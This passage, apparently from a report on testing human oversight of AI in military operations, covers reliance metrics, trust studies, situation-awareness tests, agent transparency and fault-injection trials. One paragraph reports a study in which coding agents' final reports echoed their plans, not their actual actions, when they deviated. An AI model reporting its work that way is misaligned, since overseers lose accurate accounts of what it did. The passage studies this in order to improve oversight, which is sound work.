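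Schemmer and colleagues tried out the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 percent accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, to have enough errors to study. Among people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30 percent, which the researchers interpret as severe under-reliance, and relative self-reliance was 72 percent.

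That interpretation is doubtful. These participants were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 50 percent of the time on the reviews they saw. Unless they could tell good advice from bad, their best policy was never to switch to the AI's answer. They sometimes switched, and their accuracy fell slightly, to 53.9 percent. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, had a relative AI reliance of 39 percent, and the difference from the first group was on the border of statistical significance. Their trust ratings were practically the same as the first group's, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no difference.

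The two-step procedure has become common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them asked for an initial decision. Of the 22, ten used the older measures of over- and under-reliance, ten used those of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third scheme, which focuses on how the technology influences the person. The labels can be confusing. A person who starts wrong, gets right advice and switches shows "appropriate reliance" under the older measures, "correct AI reliance" under Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third scheme. The third scheme also uses odds ratios instead of proportions, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

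Asking people for a first answer changes the job. A drone operator watching four feeds will not write down an opinion before looking at the machine's. Committing to an answer may also make people more stubborn or more careful. Raees and Papangelis point to other differences between these experiments and real work. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

### Separating too much reliance from reliance in the wrong cases

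Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in the usual definitions of reliance. When a team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, the human seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet most of the team's errors turn out to be cases where the human accepted wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance. The operator in the example fits this pattern, having accepted wrong advice 28 times and rejected correct advice 16 times.

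Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that the operator follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the operator's own. In the example, the two differ in 60 cases, and the operator follows the AI in 32 of them, or 53 percent. To judge whether that is too many or too few, they compare the operator with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

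Suppose that the display also shows whether the AI's confidence is high or low, and that the operator has nothing else to go on. In the 60 disagreements, confidence is high 40 times, and the AI is right in 35 of those cases. It is low 20 times, and the AI is right in five. Guo and colleagues would then calculate four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the human and the AI working alone, which is 80 percent.
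- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. This person follows the AI when its confidence is high and the human when it is low, and gets 50 of the disagreements right. With the 120 cases in which both were right from the start, that makes 170 out of 200, or 85 percent.
- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when they may follow the AI only as often as the real operator did. With 32 chances instead of 40, the expected score is 164 out of 200, or 82 percent.
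- The operator's actual score is 78 percent.

The operator falls seven points short of the benchmark. Three of those points are reliance loss, from following the AI too rarely, and four are discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. So an operator who accepts 70 percent of wrong advice may still be relying on the AI too little. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here five points, to give 0.6 and 0.8.

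The distinction changed how at least one well-known experiment is interpreted. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

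In another reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting the participants too. Even perfect calibration could not have made those teams much better than the AI alone. A tester can check for this in advance by measuring the human and the AI separately.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because the ideal decision-maker can in effect memorise the answers, which makes the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with similar reviews grouped together and reached the same conclusions. A military trial with 40 unrepeatable engagements would have much less data.

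### Whether teams beat the better partner

In the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which the team does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which it does better than both the human and the AI alone. The operator in the example, who scores 70 percent alone and 78 percent with an AI that scores 80, has augmentation without synergy. On average, the experiments showed no synergy. They used systems that are now old and covered very different tasks, so the average cannot predict how a particular team will do today. The finding is still a good reason to include the AI working alone as a comparison in trials where possible.

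More recent experiments help explain why synergy is rare. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people corrected wrong AI advice only 40.0 percent of the time, or 37.7 percent when it came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. People who let most of the AI's errors through make few corrections to offset the good advice they reject.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Most of these studies test members of the public on tasks they have never done before, but Ranes and colleagues tested 17 active-duty Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators used a computer simulation in which they monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They practised until they were competent, then completed four trials of about five minutes each.

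Automation was available for every task. The aviators could switch it on whenever they liked (delegation) or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped (compliance). The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two, in random order. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust). After each trial, they completed the Jian checklist, which measured their trust in the automation they had just used (state trust).

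Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust (p = 0.047). Neither score significantly predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they delegated a task or whether they complied with a prompt (p-values from 0.386 to 0.990).

The type of task did predict delegation. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 opportunities and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continual adjustment, which makes them natural tasks to hand over. Workload predicted compliance. The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Delegation was more strongly associated than compliance with the total time the automation stayed on.

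The system's reliability made no detectable difference to how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both reliability levels seemed good enough to aviators who had three other tasks to do. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference. The aviators did not adjust their reliance to the system's performance, which calibration requires.

Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect. With 17, a simple correlation between behaviour and a trait measured once per person is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.48. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice. If the true correlation among aviators were the same, an experiment with 17 of them would fail to detect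 it more than half the time. The four checklists per person add some information about state trust, but less than 68 separate people would. All but one of the aviators were men. Nobody could crash, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulation lacks the complexity of real flying and that they tested a narrow range of reliability.

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), by Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues at the training company CAE, found a link between trust and behaviour using a different method. In the study, 28 people supervised four or eight simulated drones searching for survivors of a tornado. The software recommended flight paths, some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could inspect a recommendation before deciding, accept or reject it unseen, or ignore it. As they worked, they pressed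 a key to rate their trust from 1 to 5, both at regular prompts and whenever it changed.

The latest rating was significantly related to what people did next, and unseen acceptance was more common when trust was high. But there were only 23 unseen acceptances in 841 sets of recommendations. The statistical test also treated every response as independent, although each person gave about 30, so the result looks more certain than it is.

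The results of the two experiments are compatible. Hartzler and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the recommendations moments before they acted on them, whereas the aviators rated the automation as a whole after the trial. A rating probably predicts behaviour better when it concerns the same decision at about the same time. Even then the prediction is modest, since a correlation of 0.425 means that people's ratings accounted for 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed advice.

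### Why operators must be free to refuse

If Ranes and colleagues had ordered the aviators to keep the automation on, all of them would have relied on it all the time, however much they trusted it, and the log would have measured only their obedience. The same problem arises less obviously when a trial plan requires crews to "exercise the system", when the system has no manual mode, or when the schedule leaves no time to check anything. Such a trial can still show how well the team performs with the system, but H and F are both 100 percent by design, so they don't measure the operators' judgement.

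Testers can fix this by letting operators choose between using the system and a workable alternative. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four drones whose software identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For each target, the students could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the software's answer without looking. In some groups all four drones were perfectly accurate, and in others one was right only 70 percent of the time.

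Students who had one bad drone among their four and did not know the drones' accuracy trusted and checked all four about equally. Students who knew the drones' accuracy and received feedback rated the bad drone as less trustworthy, but their own accuracy improved only slightly. The researchers could see that students were failing to single out the bad drone only because students were free to reject the software's answers.

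Testers learn little about trust from letting operators choose whether to check recommendations if checking takes no time away from other work. Hartzler's participants inspected 81 percent of the recommendations before deciding, probably because they had time to, and an operator who checks everything behaves the same way at any level of trust. Testers therefore need to give operators enough other work to limit the time for checking, but not too much, since overloaded operators will accept advice that they don't trust.

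Letting operators choose when to use the system also makes it harder to work out what the system contributes. Among the aviators, an extra 10 percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. Ranes and colleagues conclude that automation improved performance. This is plausible, but aviators who were coping well may just have been better at remembering to switch it on. A trial with enough people could assign some to work by hand, some to use the system throughout and some to choose. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the system, and the third would show when people choose to use it.

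### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Survey experiments can offer the same choice to far more people, although the stakes are imaginary. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military scenario with help from an AI or a human analyst. The experiment tested for automation bias (relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies) and algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine despite evidence that it is better).

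People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a short familiarisation course could lead some of them to rely on AI too much. But the respondents were not assigned to learn about AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

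Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this job. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by running the same experiment on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and comparing them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and better-calibrated trust.

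Kahn and colleagues think that military education and teaching about AI may be responsible, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Timing is another possible explanation, because the cadets took part in May 2025, about two years after Horowitz and Kahn had published the public's results, and in the meantime chatbots had given many people their first experience of a fluent machine making mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and had not yet served as officers. Still, the result suggests that findings about the public may not apply to military operators, which is a problem for the field because most participants in its studies are novices.

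### Heart rate, skin and eyes

Physiological sensors record continuously without interrupting the operator, but most of their signals reflect arousal. A pilot's heart may speed up because they distrust the automation, because they trust it but the mission is dangerous, or because they have just had coffee. Ranes and colleagues excluded anyone who had consumed caffeine in the previous 16 hours or nicotine in the previous two. They recorded heart activity and eye movements but left them out of their trust analysis because they considered arousal closer to stress than to trust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) reject heart rate for the same reason in *CRiDiT*, which describes a test system for tracking trust in a chatbot.

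Hartzler and colleagues note other obstacles to using sensors, which are expensive, require training and can get in the operator's way. Their participants wore a wristband that measured pulse, skin conductance and temperature, but the published analysis does not use the data.

Gaze is more useful than the other signals because looking is itself a behaviour. If a driver stops glancing at the terrain display once the vehicle is driving itself, that is fairly direct evidence that they have stopped checking it, but it does not show why. Heart rate and skin conductance are better for measuring stress, which testers also need to know about.

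### Is calibrated trust just reliance under another name?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how good the AI is, count how often people follow it, and report the result as a finding about trust.

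There is plenty of evidence for this charge. Shaw states that researchers usually define trust operationally as reliance. Ding and colleagues calculate a trust score from whether users accept the chatbot's output and how they rate it. After weighting, acceptance makes up about 85 percent of the score and ratings about 15 percent.

A trust score based on acceptance makes it true by definition that trust leads to reliance, and it counts other causes of reliance as trust. The aviators complied more often when their workload was higher, so their scores would have been higher when they were busier, even though neither trust questionnaire predicted compliance. A program office might then conclude that its crews had confidence in a system when they were only short of time.

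One reply to the complaint about labels is that testers do not need to measure trust as an attitude. The operator's action determines whether a target is correctly identified, and Guo and colleagues can assess the quality of that action without referring to trust. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude from their review that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, so researchers should measure appropriate reliance directly and call it that. The reply is sound, and questionnaires can still help diagnose why an operator accepted bad advice.

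Benk and Sokol raise another objection, which better formulas do not address. Every measure in this section needs someone to mark the advice right or wrong. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is right about the length. The hiker takes that path, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's reliance was appropriate by any of the formulas, even though path length was the wrong basis for the choice. They consider Guo's method valid only where the goals, options and possible outcomes are already settled.

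How much this objection matters for military testing depends on the system. A vehicle in a photograph is either hostile or not, and a tester who knows which can calculate H, F and d′. A planning aid that recommends one of three routes for an attack has no known correct answer, because nobody learns what would have happened on the other two. Testers can still log how often commanders accept its plans, how long they spend checking them and what they change, but those figures cannot show whether the commanders relied on it too much.

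## Tests of what operators can see and predict

A reliance log can show that a driver left the supply vehicle in control as it approached the water, but not whether the driver could have known that the vehicle had classified the water as firm ground. To find that out, testers have to ask the driver factual questions and check the answers. Whether a display passes this kind of test depends on whether operators answer correctly, regardless of how many sensor readings it shows.

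Military testers more often ask operators to rate their own awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that operational tests mostly use surveys to measure situation awareness. One popular survey, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, asks operators how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much they could give. Critics object that the survey mostly measures workload. Its scores predict mission performance only weakly, and a meta-analysis suggests that they do not predict how well people answer factual questions about the same mission. This is unsurprising, since operators who don't know they have missed something have no reason to report low awareness.

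Mission results can't replace tests of awareness either. Green and colleagues point out that good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A mission can also succeed despite poor awareness, as when a driver who never saw the water arrives safely because the vehicle took the other fork.

### Freezing the mission

The best-known factual test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. It follows her division of situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

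Testers first interview experienced operators to list their goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision depends on. For example, a supply driver deciding whether to let the vehicle continue needs to know where the water is, whether it is too deep and whether the planned route enters it. The testers turn each of these items into a question. The driver then begins a simulated run, which the testers stop at a random moment. The screens go blank, the driver answers the questions from memory, and the run resumes. Afterwards the testers compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment.

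The score is the percentage of correct answers, and testers should break it down by question. Suppose 20 drivers each face three freezes. They correctly report the vehicle's position 54 times out of 60 but correctly predict its next turn only 21 times. The combined score of 62.5 percent would hide that the display shows the vehicle's position well but its next turn badly. If the question about the next turn had four options, guessing alone would have produced about 15 correct answers.

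Freezing interrupts the task, and blanking the screens makes it partly a memory test. A driver who never memorises the battery level because it is always in the corner of the screen will get a question about it wrong. The method also needs a simulator or a tightly controlled exercise, because testers cannot freeze a live battle. Green and colleagues suggest adding separate trials of less than a day to an operational test.

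Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, adapt the method to AI by asking operators what the system did, why it did it and what it will do next. Testers can check answers to the first and third questions against a log. Answers to the second are harder to mark, because the testers themselves may not know why a neural network slowed a vehicle down.

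### Asking while the screens stay on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues published in 1995, removes the need to answer from memory. The simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when the work allows. The question then appears, and the operator may look up the answer.

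The main score is the time from the question to a correct answer. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, responds quickly. Testers also need to report accuracy. If one driver answers nine out of ten questions correctly in an average of 3 seconds, and another answers five correctly in an average of 2.5 seconds, the second driver would rank higher when only correct answers are timed.

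SPAM leaves the mission running but gives the operator an extra task, and a question may alert the operator to a problem. For example, a driver asked about the depth of the water ahead will look for water. Operators accept questions when they have time, so the method collects few answers from the busiest moments, which may matter most to the testers.

According to the meta-analyses that Green and colleagues cite, both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well, so the choice can depend on the job. A driver who may have to take over suddenly must already have the facts in mind, so a freeze is a fair test. A supervisor with eight drones and a good map mostly needs to find information quickly.

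### Asking what the system will do next

A prediction test targets the operator's mental model more directly. Testers record the system in a range of situations, including some where it makes mistakes. They play each recording up to a decision, pause it and ask the operator what the system will do next, then check the answer against the system's log. Operators have to predict what the system will do rather than what it should do, so the correct answer is sometimes that it will make a mistake.

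*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms of simulation. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, then predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, output and explanation for one case, then predict the system's output for a different input. For example, a driver who has watched the vehicle stop at a puddle in daylight might have to predict what it would do at dusk.

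Raw accuracy can be misleading. If the vehicle drives on in 80 of 100 recordings and stops in 20, someone who always answers "drives on" scores 80 percent without understanding anything. One correction is

skill = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the score for always giving the commonest answer. An operator with 85 percent accuracy then has a skill of 0.25. It is also worth reporting accuracy separately for the stops, since those are the cases that an inattentive operator would miss.

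Prediction tests can't be run without affecting what they measure, because they make operators think about the system's next move, which they might not do on an ordinary run. If testers reveal the answers, they also train the operators. Testers should therefore run prediction tests after any trial that measures how much operators rely on the system.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a modified question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

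The choice of modified questions affected people's predictions far more than the explanations did. When only a word such as "all" or "some" changed, people predicted the answer correctly 82 percent of the time without an explanation. When the change reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A contractor who chose the test cases could therefore change the score greatly, so the testers should choose them.

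### Finding the boundary before asking about it

Boundary awareness is knowing where a system stops working. A prediction test, in which testers show operators a series of situations and ask which ones the system can handle, seems well suited to measuring it. Testers must first find the boundary themselves before they can mark the answers.

Suppose the army will accept a failure rate of at most 10 percent, and testers send the supply vehicle through water of increasing depth.

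| Water depth | Runs | Failures | True failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cm | 40 | 0 | 0–9% |
| 10–20 cm | 20 | 0 | 0–17% |
| 20–30 cm | 20 | 9 | 23–68% |
| 30–40 cm | 20 | 20 | 83–100% |

Operators are right if they would send the vehicle through 5 cm of water and wrong if they would send it through 25 cm. The correct answer at 15 cm is unknown, because the failure rate could be well above the limit even though twenty runs produced no failures. Testers therefore can't count either a confident or a cautious answer as wrong, and they have to make more runs at that depth or leave the question out.

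Real boundaries also depend on several conditions at once. The vehicle might cope with 15 cm of water at noon but not at dusk, and testing just four depths in five kinds of light means 20 combinations. A software update can move the boundary, making both the answer key and the operators' knowledge out of date. Unless testers test the vehicle to find the boundary, and do so again after each update, they can only measure whether operators agree with the manual.

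### Does a more transparent system help?

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory applied Endsley's three levels to what a software agent shows its operator. In their model, the first level covers the agent's goals and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. According to Sanneman and Shah, answers to SAGAT-style questions suggested that people understood and predicted agents better when displays covered more of these levels.

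In 2016 Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested whether making an agent more transparent improves decisions. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup, and the participant picked one. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent lacked some outside information, such as what the commander wanted, so its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. Participants made better choices as transparency increased, and neither their workload nor their response time went up.

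In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson report three experiments on transparency with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The first two made the plant's low-level automation visible, including its controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and this appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third, the automation carried out operating procedures by itself and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

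Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. The third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and its display, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. But modern AI agents are much more like the automation in the third experiment, since they carry out long sequences of steps and the operator has to follow the sequence as well as the current state.

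In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model weighted each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the same model's estimate. People who saw the workings of a simple version were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded these participants.

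A tester who had run only the prediction test would have recommended the clearer model. Operators in the field need to predict what a system will do and to notice when it is wrong, which are separate skills.

The Mercado experiment may have had better results because its participants had information that the agent lacked. They could compare the agent's reasoning with the commander's wishes and see the conflict. The apartment hunters had to notice for themselves that something about the apartment was unusual, and the list of weights didn't show it.

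### Following the work of an AI agent

AI agents that write software or search the web produce a lot of text about their own work, which may include a plan, a log of their actions, a stream of reasoning and a final report. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people get less from this text than its volume implies.

People who use coding agents often don't read the agents' plans. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten users, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Some reasoned that they could undo the work or check the code later. Felder and colleagues then built a tool that breaks a plan into parts that users can question and edit. The 16 developers who tried it reported feeling more in control and spent longer reviewing. These results show more engagement with the plan, but to test observability, researchers would also need to plant errors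 in the plans and count how many the developers found.

Agents' final reports leave out most of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. Sessions with a log averaged about 65 actions, and the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Some omission is sensible, since few people want to read about every action. A more worrying finding is that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. The study doesn't establish how often reports were false, because the automated check for that disagreed too often with human judgement.

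Better presentation of the log has improved speed more than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of its answers were wrong. With the standard log, participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 37 correctly and found errors faster. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.64 with the standard log. In an earlier study by the same team, people often defended wrong answers by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

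The reasoning text that some models write before answering is harder still to interpret. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from such texts and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted one as a cause. Eighty graduates then tried to pick the cause from four sentences and were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

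This is one way to produce an answer key for "why" questions, but the correct answers can be counterintuitive. In one example, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. An earlier sentence gives the same distance, and most readers would pick it as the cause. Deleting it changes nothing, presumably because the distance is also in the original question. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The readers' choice reasonably explains where the information came from, so the low score partly reflects a strict definition of cause. Even so, anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning as they would a colleague's notes may misjudge what caused its output.

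Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested supervision as a whole. Thirty-six programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Surveys may therefore work better if they ask operators what they did instead of how sure they are.

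Operators may catch more errors if they take part while the agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 16 people, users who joined in a spreadsheet agent's decisions caught errors that a later review would have missed. Taking part uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Do operators need transparency at all?

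In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that trust has never depended on transparency. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why dogs behave as they do. In Wood's view, these relationships have familiarity in common, and soldiers should treat opaque AI systems as handlers treat military dogs.

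Under the proposal, handlers would be present during the system's training, see its data and mistakes, and try to trick it. They would go with it into the field, help diagnose its faults afterwards and bear responsibility for what it does. Wood expects this to give them reliable gut feelings about when the system is likely to fail, which would be useful when there is no time to read an explanation.

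The examples show that people can trust what they don't understand, but not that this trust is calibrated. The dog owner may be wrong. Wood concedes that familiarity does not always make owners better at predicting their animals, and that some technical knowledge is necessary too. There is also some evidence against relying on general experience. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who often used AI agents were no better at catching hidden defects, but skill in the programming language did help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Wood could fairly reply that using many agents is different from helping to train one.

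The flooded wood is a hard case for both views. A handler who had watched the vehicle train on dry roads would never have seen how it behaves in water. Forty successful runs would make the handler trust their gut feeling more without making it more accurate. A frightened dog may hesitate at the edge, but a driving model that mistakes water for firm ground can approach it as it would a road. Wood accepts that new environments will always be a challenge for AI and that handlers must know this. Knowing that the training data contained no water would let the handler save the vehicle, and developers could tell any operator this in one sentence.

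Transparency would help only if the display showed information that could reveal the system's mistakes. If it labelled a picture of a pond "firm ground", a driver who looked at it could spot the contradiction. A reading of "97 percent confident" would make matters worse. Wood also acknowledges that explanations could either support a handler's judgement or create a false sense of security, and calls for experiments to find out which they do.

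Such an experiment could divide operators into four groups by whether they had taken part in the system's training and whether their display shows how the system classifies the ground. All would predict what the vehicle will do on familiar roads and in conditions missing from its training, and they could answer "I can't tell". If the operators who had taken part in training did better only on familiar roads, Wood's gut feelings would not transfer to the cases where operators most need them. If they answered "I can't tell" at the water's edge and stopped the vehicle while the others drove in, the army would have a good reason to pay for their time.

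## Tests of whether operators can redirect or stop the system

An overseer who notices a problem must also be able to stop the system in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking that people can do this. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has had training. In the second, an experimenter has overseers monitor the system for a set period and records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The experiment needs specialist staff, and testers may have to repeat it after software updates or changes of personnel. The checklist is much cheaper, but a system could pass it even if no one has ever stopped it in time.

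### The five parts of governability

The Pentagon's principle of governability calls for the ability to disengage a misbehaving system. This ability is easier to test in five parts: whether a suitable control exists, whether the system responds to it, whether the operator notices that it is needed, whether the operator acts in time, and whether the action improves the outcome.

Inspectors can check that the controls for redirecting or stopping a system exist. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act offers a starting list: overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A stop command that cuts a drone's motors in flight does not meet that last condition, because the drone falls. Engineers can bench-test whether a system responds to commands when it is busy or the radio link is poor.

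The other three parts need operators. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that help explain why an operator fails. To notice a problem, overseers must have the right information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To act, they need authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. For example, a driver who needs a sergeant's permission to stop a convoy may spend longer radioing for it than braking.

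### A fault-injection trial

In a fault-injection trial, testers deliberately make the system fail and record what the operator does. Suppose 20 drivers each supervise the supply vehicle on six simulated runs while answering radio messages. In two of the six, at unpredictable points, the testers make the driving model classify water as firm ground. The other four contain no fault, but some include harmless lookalikes such as wet tarmac.

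| Part | What testers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control exists | Stop, speed-limit and reroute commands present | 3 of 3 |
| System obeys | Bench commands carried out within the specified time | 198 of 200 |
| Operator notices | Faults that the driver reports or reacts to | 32 of 40 |
| Operator acts in time | Noticed faults with a command before the deadline | 24 of 32 |
| Action improves outcome | Timely commands that beat doing nothing | 21 of 24 |
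| Needless interventions | Fault-free runs in which the driver intervened | 12 of 80 |

The stop command works 99 percent of the time in bench tests, but the drivers prevent harm in only 21 of 40 faults (53 percent). That share would rise to 66 percent if every driver noticed every fault and the success rates of the later steps stayed the same, or to 70 percent if every driver who noticed a fault acted in time. The army should therefore look at timing first.

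Testers can judge whether a command helped by rerunning the simulation from the same moment without it. In the three cases where the command did not help, the driver might have stopped the vehicle halfway across a ford, where the current carried it away.

Drivers intervened needlessly in 15 percent of fault-free runs, and faults are much rarer in the field than in a trial. If one run in a hundred has a fault, then in 1,000 runs the drivers will deal with about five of the ten faults and intervene needlessly about 149 times. A commander whose convoy keeps stopping for nothing may tell the drivers to leave the vehicle alone. These projections are rough, because drivers who meet a fault in every third run, as in the trial, learn to expect one. They will probably be less alert, and less jumpy, on ordinary runs.

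Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, injected faults into a flight simulation with 12 pilots. The pilots steered and monitored lights and gauges while a computer helped with targeting. In one condition the computer found the target, chose the weapon and fired. In another the pilot fired. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets in each automated trial.

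Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept control of the trigger than when targeting was fully automatic, and Hancock concludes that pilots should retain control over weapon release. The result supports keeping pilots active, but it comes from a separate monitoring task. Each trial included only one wrong weapon, so even a perfect record of catching the errors would have been based on 12 cases.

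### The time budget

An operator acts in time if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + system delay < time before harm

The nuclear industry uses a similar breakdown. A method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, models an operator's action as detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Analysts then estimate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure for the time required, such as the average, can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews.

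Suppose the supply vehicle will reach the water 12 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and a trial produces these times:

| Stage | Average (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Diagnosis | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Decision | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Action | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| System delay | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.5 | 2.5 |

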